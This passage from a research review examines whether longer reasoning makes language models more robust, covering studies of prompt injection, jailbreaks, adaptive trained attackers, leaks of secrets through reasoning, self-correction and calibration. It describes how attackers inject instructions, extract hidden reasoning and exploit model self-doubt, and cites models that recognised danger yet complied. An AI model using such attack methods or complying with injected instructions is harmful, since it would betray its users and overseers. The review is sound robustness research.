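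Zaremba and colleagues found that an attacker could sometimes make a model, especially o1-mini, think less, which made it easier to fool. But at every effort setting except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5 percent of cases where the model thought longest than in the typical case. The researchers describe these models as stuck in unproductive loops. The comparison doesn't prove that the extra thinking did damage, because an unusually hard attack might cause both the long thinking and the failure. It does show that a long chain of thought is no sign that the answer is safe. OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a short summary of the work, adds that nobody had tried to teach the models to use their thinking time well, so there may be room for improvement.

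Longer thinking can lower accuracy even without an attacker. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks designed to produce this effect. The same kind of models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests however long they reasoned, so the problem would not have shown up on ordinary benchmarks.

### Attackers who can reach the reasoning

In OpenAI's tests, an attack counted as a success only if it changed the final answer. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if the intermediate steps count too.

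The researchers first checked whether OpenAI's result holds for smaller models with public weights. They tested 12 of these, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and set limits on their thinking from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. If a model reached its limit, they cut it off and asked for the answer. If it stopped early, they added the word "Wait" to keep it going.

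Longer thinking did help. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, ignored about 35 percent of injected instructions with 100 tokens of thinking and about 75 percent with 16,000. Its success rate at keeping a secret key from attackers rose from about 60 to 80 percent. As in OpenAI's tests, refusals of harmful requests hardly changed in any of the models. The prompts again told the models not to follow instructions inside the supplied data, and Wu and colleagues think the extra thinking worked mainly by letting the models recognise and apply that rule. Part of the improvement may also be an artefact of the 100-token baseline, which stops a reasoning model when it has barely begun.

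The trend reversed when the researchers checked the reasoning, rather than the answer, for the attacker's goal. For R1-Qwen-14B, the share of prompt injection cases in which the reasoning did not contain that goal fell from about 90 percent at 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20 percent at 16,000.

Some of this is simple arithmetic. Suppose that each token has a chance p of revealing what the attacker wants, whatever came before it. The chance that a chain of T tokens reveals it at least once is

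1 − (1 − p)^T.

If p is 0.0001, this comes to about 1 percent over 100 tokens, 9.5 percent over 1,000 and 80 percent over 16,000. A model with a very low chance of failing at each step could still be likely to fail over a long chain.

The formula assumes that the risk per token never falls, which anyone who thinks reasoning protects the model would dispute. If the model became more careful as it went on, so that p halved after every 1,000 tokens, the total risk would level off at about 18 percent however long the chain became. The measured results for R1-Qwen-14B look more like a risk that persists. In either case, the total can't go down, because a secret stays revealed once the model has written it.

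Wu and colleagues emphasise that how much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who hides an instruction in a document usually wants to change what the model finally does, and gains little if the model discusses the instruction and then rejects it. The low figure for R1-Qwen-14B therefore makes the danger look larger than it is. But a leaked key or a dangerous set of directions in the reasoning is useful to the attacker even if the final answer is a refusal. Partly for this reason, developers often hide the reasoning from users, although attackers have sometimes extracted it anyway.

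Hiding the reasoning doesn't help if the model can act while it thinks. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling models they could call outside software while reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning, a small Microsoft model, avoided unsafe calls every time with 100 tokens of thinking but only about 87 percent of the time with 8,000. The calls were only text, so the result only roughly indicates what a working agent would do. It does show how recovery can come too late, as it often did in Go, because a model that realises its mistake after 5,000 tokens can't take back an email it sent after 2,000.

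### Thinking from a distorted first impression

OpenAI's researchers found that longer thinking helped much less against attacks using images than against attacks using text. They showed a version of o1 a set of photographs that other researchers had altered slightly to fool Google's Bard chatbot. The model mislabelled 46 percent of them with little thinking and 39 percent with the most. Longer thinking also made it better at labelling the unaltered photographs, so some of that small gain may have come from better labelling in general rather than from resistance to the attack.

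*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposed an explanation called the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, or RICH. Under this hypothesis, extra computation helps more when the components of an attacked input are closer to what the model saw in training. A model that badly misperceives an image has no sound information to reason from. The researchers therefore expected thinking to help most in models that were already fairly robust.

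They illustrated this with an altered photograph of an American coot, a black water bird. Three image models described the picture, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from Anthropic, tried to identify the subject from each description. A model with no training on altered images described a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" after both short and long thinking. The model with the most such training described a black bird, possibly a duck. From that description, Claude named the wrong bird after short thinking and the right one after long thinking.

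The next table shows how models did when they classified 200 images themselves, with and without reasoning first. The two large models in the last rows chose among 1,000 labels and the others among 30, so only the changes with reasoning are comparable between the two groups.

| Model | Training on altered images | Correct on unaltered images, without and with reasoning | Correct on altered images, without and with reasoning |
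|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5%, 82.0% | 38.0%, 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 61.5%, 71.0% | 56.0%, 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavy | 62.0%, 72.5% | 62.0%, 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None | 63.5%, 68.5% | 27.0%, 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None | 57.0%, 67.5% | 13.0%, 18.0% |

Reasoning helped the two robust models as much on altered images as on unaltered ones, while the other three lost about half the benefit or more. The differences are small, though. With reasoning, LLaVA-v1.5 got 13 more of the 200 altered images right, and the lightly trained model got 19 more.

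In a stronger test, the attacker computed a new alteration for each model, step by step, until the model answered wrongly. The prompt asked about an object in the picture, such as the shape of a football, and told the model to trust an accompanying sentence that gave the right answer. The researchers increased the computation by repeating that sentence. With five repetitions, the attacker needed 63 steps on average to fool the heavily trained model, up from 25 with no sentence at all. For the untrained model, the average rose only from about 6 to 7. Repeating a hint is a crude substitute for thinking, but McDonald and colleagues found a similar pattern in a reasoning model, InternVL 3.5. Thousands of tokens of reasoning made it significantly more robust only after they had trained its image-reading component on altered pictures. Given an altered picture of a weevil, the retrained model mentioned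 the characteristic snout 28 times in its reasoning. The original model's reasoning mentioned the snout four times and described it as absent, and the model answered wrongly.

The Go engine that had trained through nine rounds of ring attacks also benefited more from extra search than the original KataGo did. Both results suggest that thinking strengthens a defense that training has begun to build. This weakens the argument from reasoning, which depends on thinking working against weaknesses that nobody has anticipated. However, an attack can be close to the training data even if developers never trained on it. Language models are trained on so much text that a new text attack may consist of familiar parts, which could explain why o1 handled text attacks so much better than image attacks. Training also doesn't always make longer thinking more useful. Some versions of InternVL gained little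 from it, apparently because training had already produced most of the available improvement.

Flaws planted in a model's weights can also persist when the model reasons for longer. In one test in *Thought-Transfer* (2026), more thinking at first reduced the planted errors by 12 percent, but the errors returned when the model thought for more than about 4,000 tokens.

### Reasoning models compared with ordinary ones

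Another approach is to attack a reasoning model and a similar model that answers directly. In *Weakest Link in the Chain*, Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025) did this for three pairs of models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families, using 35 attacks of seven types. The attacks succeeded 42.51 percent of the time against the reasoning models and 45.53 percent against the others.

The differences were much larger for some types of attack. Requests to produce malicious web code succeeded 33 percent of the time against the ordinary models and 4 percent of the time against the reasoning models. One automated attack became more successful overall, rising from 31 to 63 percent, but its results varied between model pairs. Its success rate rose from 4 to 81 percent in the DeepSeek pair and fell from 48 to 26 percent in the Llama pair.

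The average also depends heavily on which attacks the researchers included. Seventeen of the 35 were variants of one type, while the automated attack that did so well against reasoning models counted only once. If each of the seven types had equal weight, the result would narrowly reverse, to about 45.1 percent for the reasoning models and 44.4 percent for the others. An attacker can use whatever works best, so the overall average is a poor measure of worst-case performance.

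These pairs also differ in more than reasoning. Meta made the ordinary Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, and Nvidia made the reasoning version, with 49 billion. Their developers may have given them different safety training. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of thinking than the tests that varied thinking time in one model.

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split. Attempts to get round the safety rules succeeded 74 percent of the time against DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and 85 percent against V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. But injected instructions succeeded more often against R1, at 40 percent compared with 34 percent for V3. OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini resisted both kinds of attack better than either DeepSeek model, with success rates of 57 percent for attempts to get round the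 safety rules and 16 percent for injected instructions. R1 and o3-mini both reason before they answer, so the gap between them probably reflects how much safety training each had received.

The largest gain in any of these comparisons comes from a test with an adaptive attacker. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, Young (2025) ran the same automated attack against ten models, in conversations of several turns where the attack adapted to each model's resistance. It succeeded on 97 of 100 harmful requests against Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, and on 42 of the same requests against Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version. Young attributes the difference to the thinking, but Moonshot released the two as separate models, so further training could account for some of it. The gap is much too large to be chance, although an automated judge scored the attacks and a second one agreed with it on only 79 percent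 of a sample of conversations.

Young also suggests why earlier studies disagreed about whether reasoning makes models safer. Those that found harm often used attacks designed to exploit the reasoning, while those that found a benefit used general attacks. If so, the studies that found a benefit partly measured how well reasoning protects models against attacks that weren't designed to exploit it.

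Some models reason by passing vectors of numbers from one step to the next instead of writing text. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that attacks cut the accuracy of all eight such models by at least 80 percent relative to their normal level. These models were generally less robust than models that write out their steps. This hints that writing out the steps itself gives some protection, though the models that did so were also vulnerable.

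### Doubts that failed to change the outcome

The chains of thought in these experiments also help to separate noticing a problem from recovering from it. Zhou and colleagues read R1's reasoning under attack and found three kinds of failure. Sometimes the model never raised a safety concern. Sometimes it raised one but concluded there was no problem because of how the attacker had presented the request. And sometimes it correctly identified the danger and carried out the request anyway. The model failed to notice the problem only in the first case. The second is a failure of diagnosis, and the third is a failure to recover, even though the model could have recovered just by declining to answer.

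The last pattern may not strictly be a blind spot. R1 had learned to be helpful as well as safe, and a model that identifies the danger but continues may have learned to give helpfulness more weight, which more thinking would not obviously fix.

R1 did sometimes recover under attack. Its final answers were safe in 33 percent of cases and its reasoning in 19 percent, so in at least 14 percent of cases it gave a safe answer after unsafe reasoning. In some of the examples that Zhou and colleagues describe from other tests, the model worked out harmful details before refusing. Such a late refusal protects a user who sees only the answer, but it doesn't protect against the attackers that Wu and colleagues had in mind.

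A model can also reason its way to the right conclusion and then give a different answer. In one of OpenAI's tests, the attacker had access to o1's internal workings and could feed it inputs that no ordinary user could type. The model solved an algebra problem correctly, noted that it should ignore the marked block, concluded that the answer was 259, and then wrote "42". The attacker had optimised the input to change only the answer and leave the reasoning intact, so someone checking the reasoning would have found no sign of trouble. Ordinary attackers don't have this kind of access, and when the researchers restricted it somewhat, longer thinking helped on nearly every task.

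Doubt can also do harm. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) pressed nine leading reasoning models to change their answers over several turns of conversation. Most held out significantly better than ordinary models, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. Self-doubt and going along with social pressure together accounted for half of the failures. So although the argument from reasoning relies on the thought "my judgement is wrong here", an attacker can exploit that thought by prompting it when the judgement is right.

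A model could resist an attack if its confidence matched how likely its answers were to be correct. Li and colleagues tried a defence that adds the model's own confidence to the conversation. The method works for ordinary language models but failed for reasoning models, because their long reasoning had made them overconfident. Inserting random confidence values worked better than inserting the real ones.

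### Attackers trained against current models

Most of these studies tested models that are now old, but newer models still gain a lot from thinking when instructions conflict. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether models can work out which of many conflicting instructions has priority. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 15.5 percent of the time without reasoning and 60.9 percent with high reasoning effort. The gain seemed to level off there, and the paper concludes that more effort alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Some other models rechecked every instruction several times, which added thousands of tokens without changing the final answer.

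Current models also resist fixed attacks well. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), fixed attacks succeeded at most 0.2 percent of the time in campaigns of 50,000 attempts, while adaptive attacks succeeded far more often. Fable 5 looked more robust than Opus 4.8 against one adaptive attack, largely because it more often declined to engage. Declining is a legitimate way to recover, but a high refusal rate doesn't show that the model can tell an attack from an honest request.

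The best attackers are now language models trained against a particular target, much as Wang and colleagues trained a program against KataGo. According to *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), such attackers got injected instructions past undefended open reasoning models nearly 100 percent of the time. The paper also compares two defences on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The defence that did better against fixed attacks did worse against the trained attacker, which succeeded 57 percent of the time against that defence and 37 percent of the time against the other.

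Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, come closest to repeating OpenAI's experiment under these conditions. They trained an attacker to inject instructions into the material that GPT-5.6-Terra, a recent OpenAI model, reads while doing everyday tasks such as shopping. Attackers trained by either of two earlier methods had never succeeded against this model. The new attacker's results at three levels of reasoning effort were as follows.

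| Reasoning effort | Success of a single attempt | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Medium | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| High | 17.6% | 43.6% |

Going from low to high effort reduced the success rate of a single attack attempt by only about a tenth. In OpenAI's tests of o1 on clear-cut tasks, attack success often fell to nearly zero as the model thought longer. Yin and colleagues trained the attacker only against medium effort, so the reduction might have been even smaller with an attacker trained against high effort.

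The attacker must also have succeeded often in some situations and rarely or never in others. If every attempt had an independent 18.3 percent chance of working, ten attempts would succeed at least once in about 87 percent of cases, but the actual figure was 45 percent. Blind spots in the model would produce roughly this pattern, though some of the tasks may simply have been easier to attack.

The result may differ from o1's partly because this attacker was trained against a thinking model. An attacker that learns only from its successes against such a model will end up with attacks that thinking doesn't catch. Similarly, in Go, a little search stopped the passing attacker, which had never faced search in training, but not the ring attacker, which had. GPT-5.6-Terra still defeated the trained attacker in more than four out of five single attempts, whereas KataGo with strong search lost most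 of its games. But GPT-5.6-Terra resisted nearly as well at low effort, and the experiment doesn't show how much of its resistance came from reasoning rather than from the model's training.

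## Experiments on self-correction: whether models catch their own mistakes

An attack gives a model something unusual to notice, but a mistake in its ordinary work doesn't stand out, because the same process produced the faulty step and the correct steps around it. Early language models were bad at finding such mistakes by themselves, and asking them to recheck their answers often made the answers worse.

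### Reviewing an answer without outside help

In 2023 many researchers hoped that language models could improve their answers by reviewing and revising them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that some reported successes had depended on the answer key. Earlier experimenters had used the key to stop the reviews as soon as an answer was correct, so a review could never spoil a right answer. Huang and colleagues ran the reviews with and without the key on school maths problems and multiple-choice questions about common sense.

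| Model | Test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Reviews stopped by the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | Maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Maths | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | Not tested |
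| Llama 2 (70B) | Common sense | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% | Not tested |

Without the answer key, every model did worse after reviewing its answers. Some of the drops were small. GPT-4's drop of four percentage points on a sample of 200 questions amounts to eight answers. But GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell by half. When the review request was worded in three different ways, Llama 2's accuracy on the maths problems still fell from 62 percent to between 43.5 and 58 percent after one review.

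Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't judge whether their reasoning was correct. GPT-3.5 kept its original answer on about three quarters of the maths problems. When it changed an answer, it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one more often than it fixed a mistake.

A more accurate model also has fewer errors for a review to fix and more right answers for it to spoil. GPT-4 got 95.5 percent of its maths answers right before review. Fixing half of its errors would add 2.25 percentage points, but spoiling 2.4 percent of its right answers would cancel that gain.

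Letting copies of a model criticise each other did little better. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds, producing nine responses in total, solved 83.0 percent of the maths problems. A majority vote among nine separate answers was correct on 88.2 percent, and a single answer was correct on 76.7 percent. Voting corrects occasional slips but not a blind spot that all the copies share.

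### What training on corrections changed

The models of 2023 were trained on few examples of anyone making a mistake and then fixing it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" in datasets that developers use to train models after their initial training. In five ordinary datasets, the typical example contained none. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other.

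Reasoning models learn to correct their own mistakes largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards some of a model's attempts and makes similar ones more likely. On a maths problem with a known answer, the reward usually depends on the final answer. A chain of thought that corrects a mistake before reaching that answer gets the same reward as one that never made a mistake, so the model can learn to correct itself without copying a human example.

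Reasoning models are much better than their predecessors at finding errors in written work. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) used a benchmark in which a model reads a worked solution and must locate the first mistake. GPT-4 scored between 17 and 62 percent on the five kinds of task, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored between 64 and 92 percent.

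GPT-4 and o3 differ in far more than reasoning, so two versions of the open model Qwen3-30B make a closer comparison. On word-sorting solutions, the reasoning version scored 50.8 percent and the ordinary version scored 2.8 percent. On logical deduction, the scores were 76.8 and 57.2 percent. On multi-step arithmetic, where the ordinary version was already good, the scores were almost equal at 76.4 and 76.0 percent.

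This benchmark tests diagnosis more than noticing, since the model is told to look for a mistake. But it shows that models can learn much of what they lacked in 2023. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) trained two reasoning models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, to recover from their own mistakes. They did better on hard reasoning benchmarks than models trained only on correct solutions, and kept improving with more data after training only on correct solutions had begun to falter.

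### The same error in two places

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to correct it or because it fails to use that knowledge. To separate these explanations, Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, where the experimenter wrote the error and let the model continue from it.

The simplest item asks for 1 + 1. In Tsui's example, when the model's reply already contained "The answer is 3", the model stopped there without correcting it. When the same sentence was in the user's message, the model pointed out the error and gave the answer as 2. Since the model can diagnose and repair the error when it appears to be someone else's, its failure in the first case is a failure to notice.

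Tsui ran the test on 14 open models that weren't trained to reason. The table shows how often they reached the right answer on average, including when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's text.

| Material | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's own text | Own text, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School maths, with errors a model inserted on purpose | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
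| Harder maths, with errors from real model solutions | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui measures the correction gap as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own text) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

For the average school maths scores, this is 1 − 18.3/88.1, or 79 percent. Across all the models and materials the gap averaged 64.5 percent, and adding "Wait" reduced it by 89.3 percent. (Tsui calls the gap a "self-correction blind spot", using the term more narrowly.)

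The models could correct these errors but mostly didn't when the text looked like their own. This supports the argument from reasoning, because if adding "Wait" can trigger correction, a model that has learned to write "Wait" at the right moment can trigger it for itself. Tsui found little or no gap in most reasoning models. DeepSeek's V3 corrected 57 percent of the errors in its own text, and 90 percent when "Wait" was added. Its reasoning counterpart, R1, corrected 91 percent without the added word.

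The result is less impressive because every item in these test sets contains an error, so a word that made a model doubt everything would lead to a very high score. The errors were also planted by an experimenter rather than made by the models. Tsui separately collected mistakes that three small open models had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that models could have caught but didn't. Presenting the remaining mistakes as the user's didn't help, and the models may not have known enough to catch them.

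Tsui also looked for the cause inside two of the models. Tsui calculated the average difference between a model's internal activity when the error was in its own text and when it was in the user's, then subtracted this difference, which is a direction in the model's activity, while the model ran. Llama-3.1-8B normally corrected 1.9 percent of the school maths errors in its own text. Subtracting the direction raised this to 25.8 percent, while subtracting a random direction of the same size left it at 1.9 percent. The word "Wait" hardly changed the model's activity along this direction, so there seem to be at least two ways to trigger a correction.

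Training also works. Tsui fine-tuned the same model on 5,306 examples that included corrections, almost none of them about mathematics. The model then corrected 36.3 percent of the school maths errors in its own text. It also got somewhat worse at correcting the user's errors, down from 65.2 to 55.6 percent, which accounts for part of the narrower gap between the two rates. The improvement in mathematics must have come mostly from a habit of rechecking, since the model learned little mathematics from the examples.

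*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) also found an effect of who appears to be speaking. A model corrected its error when an instruction came as a new message from the user, but repeated the error when the same instruction appeared in the model's own text.

### Confidence at the moment of the error

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, studied mistakes that models made themselves rather than planted errors. Four small open models, none of them trained to reason, solved maths problems step by step. After each step they stated how confident they were that everything so far was correct. Theron kept the problems that a model solved only some of the time, and had Claude Opus 5.5 find the first wrong step in each failed attempt. Its answers matched a check by hand in 28 of 30 cases.

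The models showed almost no sign of noticing their mistakes. Their average confidence at the first error was between 95.1 and 99.9 percent. Confidence dropped by ten points or more at 8.7 percent of Llama's errors and at less than 2 percent of the other models' errors. Using a model's confidence to tell a wrong step from a sound one taken from the same point in a solution would work 50 to 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

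Theron then changed the stated confidence at the wrong step to 95 percent in some runs and 10 percent in others, and let the model continue. The model had instructions to re-examine its work whenever the figure was below 50 percent. Theron made the same changes at correct steps to measure the effect of false alarms.

| Model | Own confidence at its first error | Errors repaired after "95%" | Errors repaired after "10%" | Points of accuracy lost when "10%" follows a sound step |
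|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1% | 23.0% | 38.0% | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 16.6% | 32.5% | 22.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 6.9% | 9.4% | 11.0 |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 99.9% | 3.5% | 38.5% | About 9 |

The number 10 contains no information about what went wrong, yet three of the four models corrected about a third of their errors or more after seeing it. They could do some of the diagnosis and recovery once an error had been detected for them. More than 60 percent of the errors still remained, even though the models were able to solve these problems.

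Doubt in the wrong place did real damage, as it had in 2023. Llama gained 15.9 points when the doubt was justified and lost 22.8 when it wasn't. An alarm that triggers this doubt therefore has to be right in at least

22.8 / (15.9 + 22.8) = 59 percent

of cases before it helps at all. For Qwen2.5 the threshold is about 28 percent, and for Mistral 81. An alarm based on these models' own confidence would come nowhere near Mistral's threshold, and the four models would need some other source of doubt.

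### Recovering from a planted thought

Reasoning models question their own reasoning unprompted, and the next experiments test whether they do so at the right time. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that had learned to reason from R1's output. They prepared four kinds of unhelpful thought: empty rambling, solutions to an unrelated question, solutions to a slightly altered version of the right question, and reasoning with mistakes that led to a wrong answer.

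When Yang and colleagues asked models whether a given thought was useful, the larger models rejected unrelated thoughts almost perfectly. All the models were poor at recognising reasoning that was on topic but wrong, and they did worse at this than at solving the same questions from scratch.

The researchers then placed the same thoughts at the start of a model's reasoning and let it continue. Every kind of thought reduced accuracy, in the worst case by a relative 92 percent. So a model could recognise a thought as irrelevant when asked, but still follow it when it appeared in its own reasoning. This is similar to what Tsui found, but in models that had been through reasoning training.

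Smaller models recovered better than larger ones when Yang and colleagues kept only the first tenth of each unrelated thought. The smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, and two other model families showed a similar trend. Telling the models to check their reasoning made almost no difference. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped most when the planted thought was wrong or answered an altered question, but even then accuracy reached at most about half its normal level.

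The researchers read 30 cases in which the 70-billion-parameter model failed to recover from a short unrelated thought. In 28 of them, the model continued in the direction of that thought, though in 29 of the 30 it stopped at least once to re-evaluate its work. Its chain of thought looks careful, but it was checking steps within the wrong problem and never noticed that the problem was wrong. I would count this either as a failure of diagnosis, since the model did question its work, or as a failure to notice the error that mattered.

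Von Recum and colleagues got a far more favourable result from a similar test. They took correct chains of thought from nine open reasoning models, changed or replaced one step, and let the same model continue. They used seven kinds of change, including a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the start of reasoning about something else. Most models still reached the right answer in nearly every case, and larger models generally did better. The two strongest kept more than 99 percent accuracy after five wrong steps, with time to reason between them.

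One of their problems shows a successful correction. Putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number N gives a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times N, so 500 + N = 9N − 12, and N is 64. The researchers inserted a false claim into the reasoning, that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the same number with a 5 in front. The model noticed a conflict and traced it to this claim, which it called "not quite right". It then went back to the wording of the problem and replaced the claim with the correct equation.

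The two studies differ in how much correct information the model had to work from. Yang and colleagues put the bad thought first, so only the question contradicted it. In von Recum and colleagues' study, a single bad step usually followed good reasoning on a problem that every model tested could solve, and changes near the start of the chain did more harm. Von Recum and colleagues consider Yang's test less realistic, and closer to an attack, because the thought didn't come from the model's own chain. That objection is fair for everyday slips, but a blind spot may be more like Yang's test because the misjudgement can shape the reasoning from its first line.

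Planted errors may also be easier to notice than natural ones. In the same two-digit problem, the researchers inserted a correct step that another model had written. The reasoning model responded with "Wait" to that step too, before accepting it as correct, so the response was partly a reaction to unfamiliar text. A model's own mistakes are written in its own style and lack this cue. The same limitation applies to other tests that insert errors, such as *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which uses false sums like 3 + 4 = 6.

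Expressions of doubt seem to matter for recovery. They normally made up about 15 percent of the sentences in these chains and became more common for a few sentences after most of the changes. Paraphrasing the earlier reasoning without changing its content removed many of these doubts. The models then continued in the more assertive style, with doubt in under 8 percent of sentences, and their accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. For most models, the chains also became much shorter. Paraphrasing alters other things too, so this doesn't prove that the missing doubts caused the errors.

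Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models, because testers need to write part of a model's reply or reasoning themselves and most closed models don't allow it. The newest closed model in Tsui's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, had an average correction gap of 41.4 percent. The strongest models of late 2026 may well do better, but outsiders can't easily repeat these experiments on them.

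### Irrelevant sentences and overlong reasoning

Noticing also includes recognising when information is irrelevant. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) searched for sentences that make models fail when added to any maths problem. To save money, they ran the search against DeepSeek V3, then tried the results on R1. They settled on three additions: advice about saving money, the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question suggesting a wrong answer, such as whether the answer could be around 175.

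In one example, the task is to find the chance of at least 10 heads in 12 coin flips when the first two are heads. At least 8 of the remaining 10 flips must then be heads, which happens in 56 of 1,024 possible sequences, or 7/128. With the sentence about cats added, the model answered 7/32, or 56/256, which is what one would get by counting the right sequences but dividing by the wrong total. Checking the total would have exposed the error.

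The headline result, that the additions tripled R1's error rate from 1.5 to 4.5 percent, overstates the effect of any one sentence because it counts a failure whenever any of the three additions led to an error. Even with no added sentence, three independent tries at a 1.5 percent error rate would produce at least one error about 4.4 percent of the time. Errors on the same problem are not independent, so chance probably explains less than that, but it could explain a good part of the increase. Individually, the additions multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0. The 1.0 appears to be for the sentence about cats. The suggested answer did the most harm, which makes sense because it is the only addition that looks like evidence.

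Adding a strange sentence also made the models write more, which is reasonable but doesn't always help. R1's responses grew to more than 1.5 times their original length in 28 percent of cases, and o1's did in 26 percent.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, longer reasoning went along with more errors. Some questions were as easy as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, with up to five irrelevant probability statements inserted before the question. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning, but only about 85 to 90 percent with long reasoning. The researchers also let models choose how long to think, sampled five answers to each question and compared the shortest with the longest. With five irrelevant statements, R1's accuracy fell from 70 percent on its shortest attempts to 30 percent on its longest. That comparison can't show that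 length caused the errors, since a model may write more when it is already having trouble. The Opus 4 result is better evidence, because accuracy also fell when the researchers set the thinking budget. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was much steadier on these questions.

The chains of thought show models getting distracted, considering the simple, correct answer, and then going back to the distraction. In terms of the three steps, the models began to recover but didn't sustain it.

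Some questions looked like famous puzzles but had trivial answers. One mentioned a room of people and the chance that two share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models often named the Birthday Paradox and began the elaborate solution, much as the chess experts fixated on the smothered mate. Adding more distractors tended to improve accuracy, most of all for o3, apparently because they made the famous puzzle harder to recognise.

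Another task asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73, and Opus 4 relied on them fairly heavily when it answered without reasoning. As it reasoned for longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predict grades less well. Giving it a few real examples of students and their grades largely fixed the problem, because it could then check its assumptions against data rather than just elaborate them.

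Not every model declined on every task, and better training may remove the effect. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that audio models performed worse or erratically when they reasoned longer, until their training also rewarded the quality of the reasoning steps. After that, more reasoning helped, up to a point.

### Whether reasoning improves calibration

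A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence should be right. Good calibration would make abstention much more useful, because low confidence would be a reliable reason to abstain.

In the most direct comparison, *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than their ordinary counterparts on every measure in 33 of 36 settings. The advantage held even on knowledge questions, where both kinds of model were about equally accurate, so it didn't come just from knowing more answers. The paper attributes it to the way reasoning models explore alternatives and adjust their confidence as they go.

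By contrast, *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that larger reasoning budgets make models overconfident. It set the budgets through the wording of the prompt, for example by asking for a direct answer or for two or three sentences of reasoning first. Prompting a model to reason longer differs from training it to reason, so this finding and the earlier one could both be correct. Reasoning training may improve calibration overall, while a longer argument for a particular answer still makes the model too sure of it. Li and colleagues saw similar overconfidence in reasoning models under attack.

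Part of the disagreement may come from asking models about their confidence at different times. *CALIBER* (2026) treats confidence before and after thinking as separate estimates and trains each against its own target. Before thinking, a model can only estimate how likely it is to solve that kind of question, but afterward it can estimate whether its particular answer is right.

Even perfect calibration wouldn't rule out a blind spot, because calibration is an average over many answers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 99 percent confidence and gets 990 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but the ten errors could all be on one kind of question that it gets wrong every time. To find such errors, testers have to compare confidence with accuracy separately for different kinds of question, which requires some idea of which kinds to check.

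## Experiments on recognising tests, tampering and unfamiliar situations

A model that can't tell which of its answers are wrong may still notice that something about its situation is odd. That could be enough to make it slow down, try another method or ask for help. Gleave's suggestion that models might learn to say "I don't know" to adversarial inputs relies on this ability.

### Telling a test from real use

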